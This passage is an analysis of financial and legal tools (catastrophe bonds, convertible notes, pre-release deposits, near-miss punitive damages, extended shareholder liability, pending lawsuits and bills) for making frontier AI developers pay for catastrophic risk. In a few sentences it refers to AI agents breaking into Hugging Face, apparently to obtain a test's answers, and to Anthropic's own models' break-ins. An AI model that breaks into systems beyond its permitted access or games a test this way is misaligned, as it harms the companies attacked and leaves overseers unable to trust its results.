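A catastrophe bond could raise money from investors who are less worried than insurers about a single enormous loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that the developer sponsor the bond and pay its coupon, as an insurer normally does. Part of the coupon would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so a developer with weak controls would pay more. If the bond were triggered, the investors' collateral would pay for the damage.

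AI Frontiers guesses that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%. That is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with about 2.3 times for new catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026. Investors would want a high return because nobody can estimate the odds of a catastrophe well and because AI shares would probably crash when one happened. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The proposal projects that the market would reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

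Even a much larger bond would hardly affect a developer's choices. A $10 billion catastrophe bond at a 3% spread costs $0.3 billion a year, while the faster release in the example adds $50 billion to the company's value if all goes well. If investors learned that the release had added a 1% chance of losing their money, and charged 2.3 times the added risk, the coupon would rise by $0.23 billion a year. For one year's increase to cancel the shareholders' average gain of $39.5 billion, the developer would need about $1,700 billion of bonds. The whole catastrophe bond market was heading for about $70 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026).

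The index might work better than the size of the coupon suggests if managers cared about their score for other reasons, such as winning business customers. It could also give lenders and shareholders a measure of safety that they now lack. But a market price would not provide this by itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that developers know far more about their models than bond investors do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before the bond was sold.

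AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, this would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. That might be the reason, but investors also avoid risks that are merely hard to estimate. AI Frontiers has also published the objection that insurance and bond markets need records of past losses, which hardly exist for frontier AI.

No frontier developer has publicly announced such a bond. The bonds that come closest cover related risks:

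- Cyber catastrophe bonds already expose investors to a huge attack carried out with AI. The fund manager Man Group expects them to withstand the disruption from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, as Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*.
- In 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of protection from the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States, according to Evans (2026), in *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*. Some investors will therefore accept a disaster that people cause on purpose.
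- Insurers have considered bonds worth up to $1 billion for data centres, but mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes, according to Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*.

Insurers usually pay the coupons on catastrophe bonds, so a developer whose model caused a cyberattack would not have paid more for the added risk.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for AI systems already in use, with yields that rise if a system's behaviour becomes less predictable. Investors can base the price on the system's record of failures. For a new frontier model, they would have to rely on tests that even the developer doesn't fully trust.

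### Debt that converts into shares after an accident

A developer could issue debt like Credit Suisse's special bonds, but with a serious safety failure as the trigger instead of a shortage of capital. After such a failure, the debt could lose its value or turn into shares.

If causing a catastrophe cancelled a developer's debt, a company that owed $50 billion and caused a large cyberattack would gain $50 billion at its lenders' expense. Lenders would charge a higher interest rate for this risk, but once they had set the rate, an accident would cost shareholders less than it would with ordinary debt. The design makes sense only if the written-off money goes to victims. The developer would then have to keep that money in safe assets instead of spending it on chips, which would make the debt a catastrophe bond.

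Conversion into shares is more promising because it can penalize the existing shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $1,000 billion has issued $50 billion of notes, and an accident short of catastrophe reduces its value to $900 billion. With ordinary notes, shareholders would keep $850 billion. If the notes instead converted into half the company's shares, the old shareholders and the noteholders would each have $450 billion. With a 20% chance of such an accident, conversion would cost the old shareholders $80 billion on average, more than they expected to gain from the faster release.

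A contract of this kind needs no insurer or new law. Anthropic already has a comparable agreement with Broadcom, which can convert its notes into Anthropic shares at a discount if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions. Basing the conditions on safety instead of revenue would reverse the incentive. This would work only for accidents that leave the company worth something, and only if managers care about dilution. Anthropic's founders would lose half of their share of the profits but keep their 50.1% of the votes.

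Noteholders would also profit from an accident, so they would have a reason to exaggerate a minor incident. A competitor that owned the notes would have a second reason, because the exaggeration could hurt its rival. The contract would therefore need an independent body to decide whether the trigger had occurred.

### Money deposited before a release

In the United States, a coal company normally has to post a bond before it starts mining, and the state can use the money if the company doesn't restore the land. A developer could similarly deposit money with a regulator before releasing a model and get it back after, say, two years without a serious incident. Unlike a court award, this money would already be set aside when victims needed it.

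The effect on shareholders depends on whether the deposit comes from cash the developer already has or from new money. If a developer deposits $50 billion that it already has, its shareholders lose nothing extra in a catastrophe, because they would have lost that cash with the rest of the company, though they do lose more in a smaller accident. If shareholders have to put in new money, the deposit adds to L in the formula. A deposit of $500 billion, paid for by selling new shares, would lower the threshold to 3.2%.

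A regulator could set the deposit in proportion to a model's measured capabilities. This would give the developer a reason to prove that the model can't do certain things, but also a reason to measure its capabilities badly. If the deposit were large, only the richest companies could release frontier models.

Coal mining also shows how such a rule can fail. States let some large companies promise to pay for the clean-up without setting aside collateral, and three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI's idea of insuring itself would have the same weakness if its other creditors could claim the money.

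### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. A company can't pay for a catastrophe, but after a near miss it still has most of its value and can pay damages.

Let q be the chance that the faster release causes a near miss. To make the developer bear the whole expected harm from a catastrophe, the court would have to set the damages F so that

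qF = pH.

With p at 1%, H at $10,000 billion and q at 20%, F is $500 billion. About $200 billion would cancel the shareholders' average gain. A company worth $900 billion after the accident could pay either sum, if necessary by handing over shares. But if near misses were rarer, with q at 5%, F would be $2,000 billion, more than the company was worth. The proposal works best against dangers preceded by several warnings and does nothing about those preceded by none.

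American law would have to change first, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil wants them even when developers have shown neither. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. At nine times, a near miss that did $1 billion of damage would cost the developer $9 billion on top of the compensation. With a 20% chance of a near miss, the expected penalty is $1.8 billion, much less than a gain of $39.5 billion.

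A jury would also have to decide how likely a catastrophe had been. In the Hugging Face case, one expert might testify that the agents had broken in only to get the answers to a test, and another that agents able to break into one company could have broken into a hospital. Their estimates of the probability could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

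### Shareholders who owe more than their stake

The most direct way to put losses on investors is to make them pay when the company's money runs out. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders owe victims whatever the company can't pay, each in proportion to her holding. In the example, someone with $10,000 of shares would owe up to $100,000 if the law covered all the harm, and $39,500 if it capped liability at the $3,950 billion needed to deter a 1% risk.

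American banks provide the best evidence. From the Civil War until the 1930s, owners of national banks and of many state banks had "double liability", meaning that if the bank failed, the authorities could demand a further payment from them of up to the face value of their shares. The officials who wound up failed national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. In *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992), the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller thought the system protected depositors well, partly because owners had a reason to close a weak bank while it could still pay its debts.

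Better evidence on risk comes from *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2019), by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs, which compares about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Some of the states limited shareholders' losses to their investment, and others made them pay more. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with limited liability. If 20 of every 100 banks got into trouble in a state with extra liability, about 26 would have done so across the border. The paper also uses national banks, which faced the same rules everywhere, to check that local conditions didn't explain the difference.

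The economist Richard Grossman had found less encouraging results for 1892 to 1930. Banks under double liability took less risk in normal times, but the difference did not hold when trouble was widespread. Grossman measured risk-taking, whereas the later study measured distress. The later study's comparison of similar banks across state borders is more convincing, but it covers only one depression.

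In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England, where states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The change applied to new marriages, so otherwise similar bankers could have very different amounts at stake depending on when they had married. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest where the wife's wealth was large compared with the banker's own investment in the bank. A banker's wedding date is less likely than his choice of bank to depend on his taste for risk, so this is some of the cleanest evidence that personal liability makes managers careful.

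These findings contrast with 2008, when bank executives with large shareholdings did no better than others. Those executives could lose only what they had invested, as is true of the founders of AI developers today, while the nineteenth-century bankers could also lose their family's other property. A law that made founders personally liable would put pressure on the people who decide when to release a model, who at Anthropic are a much smaller group than the shareholders. But a founder who doesn't believe her model is dangerous will not expect to pay.

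The banking results don't show how much liability an AI developer would need. Bank owners were liable for a sum comparable to their investment, which was enough to matter because depositors' losses were also limited by the size of the bank. An equivalent rule for the developer in the example would set L at about $1,000 billion and lower the threshold to 2.4%, still more than five times society's threshold. Most bank shareholders were also local people whom a court could find, whereas a frontier developer's shareholders include foreign governments, index funds and pension savers who never chose to own it.

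Shares might also move to owners who can't pay. The law professor Joseph Grundfest made this objection to Hansmann and Kraakman in 1992. If a wealthy American fund would have to pay billions after a disaster and an offshore company with no other assets would in practice pay nothing, the offshore company will offer more for the shares. The fund could still profit from the developer's success through contracts that track the share price. Lawmakers could extend liability to holders of such contracts, but the market would quickly produce new kinds that the law didn't cover.

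### Triggers, evasion and extinction

Any instrument that pays out after an event must define that event. AI Frontiers compares three kinds of trigger. A court judgment is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick but might have little to do with harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it charges careful developers for careless ones' mistakes.

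The Hugging Face break-in did little direct damage, so an instrument triggered by losses would probably not have paid out, while one triggered by unauthorised access would have. Such instruments would also give developers a reason not to look for break-ins or report them. Anthropic's managers might have hesitated to disclose its own models' break-ins if doing so had cost shareholders billions of dollars. A law could make the penalty several times larger for concealed incidents, but this helps only if concealment is likely to be discovered.

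If California made shareholders liable, developers might also incorporate in another state or country. But a law can apply to anyone who sells a model in the United States, wherever the company is based, and few developers would give up American customers. Judgments are harder to enforce abroad. In 1997, for example, Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce punitive damages that a California court had awarded. Companies can also avoid liability without moving, by putting their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, and the pollution evidence suggests they would. To prevent this, a law would have to make the parent company liable too.

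The objection about China is stronger. If liability slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, the next dangerous model might come from a company that no American court could reach. Liability would then have less benefit, though a slower race would still leave more time for safety work.

None of these instruments can compensate anyone after extinction. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that limited liability assumes society can pay for harm afterwards, and that only licensing and tests before release can deal with irreparable harm. Investors in catastrophe bonds would have no more financial reason than shareholders to charge for the risk of extinction. Only charges that a regulator or court imposed in advance, or after a near miss, could make a developer more careful about that risk.

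### Lawsuits and bills

Some lawyers think that American courts could impose much stricter liability without a new statute. People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, must already pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. He would also consider letting victims collect from the company that hosts the model, whereas Trout would hold only the developer liable. Trout's rule would make insurance simpler to arrange, but making hosts liable would make cloud companies more careful, as would liability for the models they resell.

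Current lawsuits mostly aim to stop developers rather than make their investors pay. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing new models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight. Eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, seeking financial penalties and limits on self-improving models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Investors seem to have given the non-profits little chance of winning, since Anthropic sold its shares for more than the top of its price range six days after they sued.

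Several bills would increase developers' liability. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they know, or have reason to know, can hack. This would apply to break-ins like those of the summer, and Murphy said that heads of AI companies could go to prison. The New England evidence suggests that the threat of prison could affect managers more than a fine on the company. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft bill on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

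Other proposals would reduce liability. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met other conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). If such a shield let shareholders keep half the company's value after a disaster, the threshold in the example would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic instead supported a bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

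In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, while also stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Investors could have less at stake than before if the federal duty were weaker than the state laws it replaced. The Democrats have since won control of Congress, which improves the chances of a stricter law, but President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. None of the bills would require catastrophe insurance or make shareholders liable beyond their investment.
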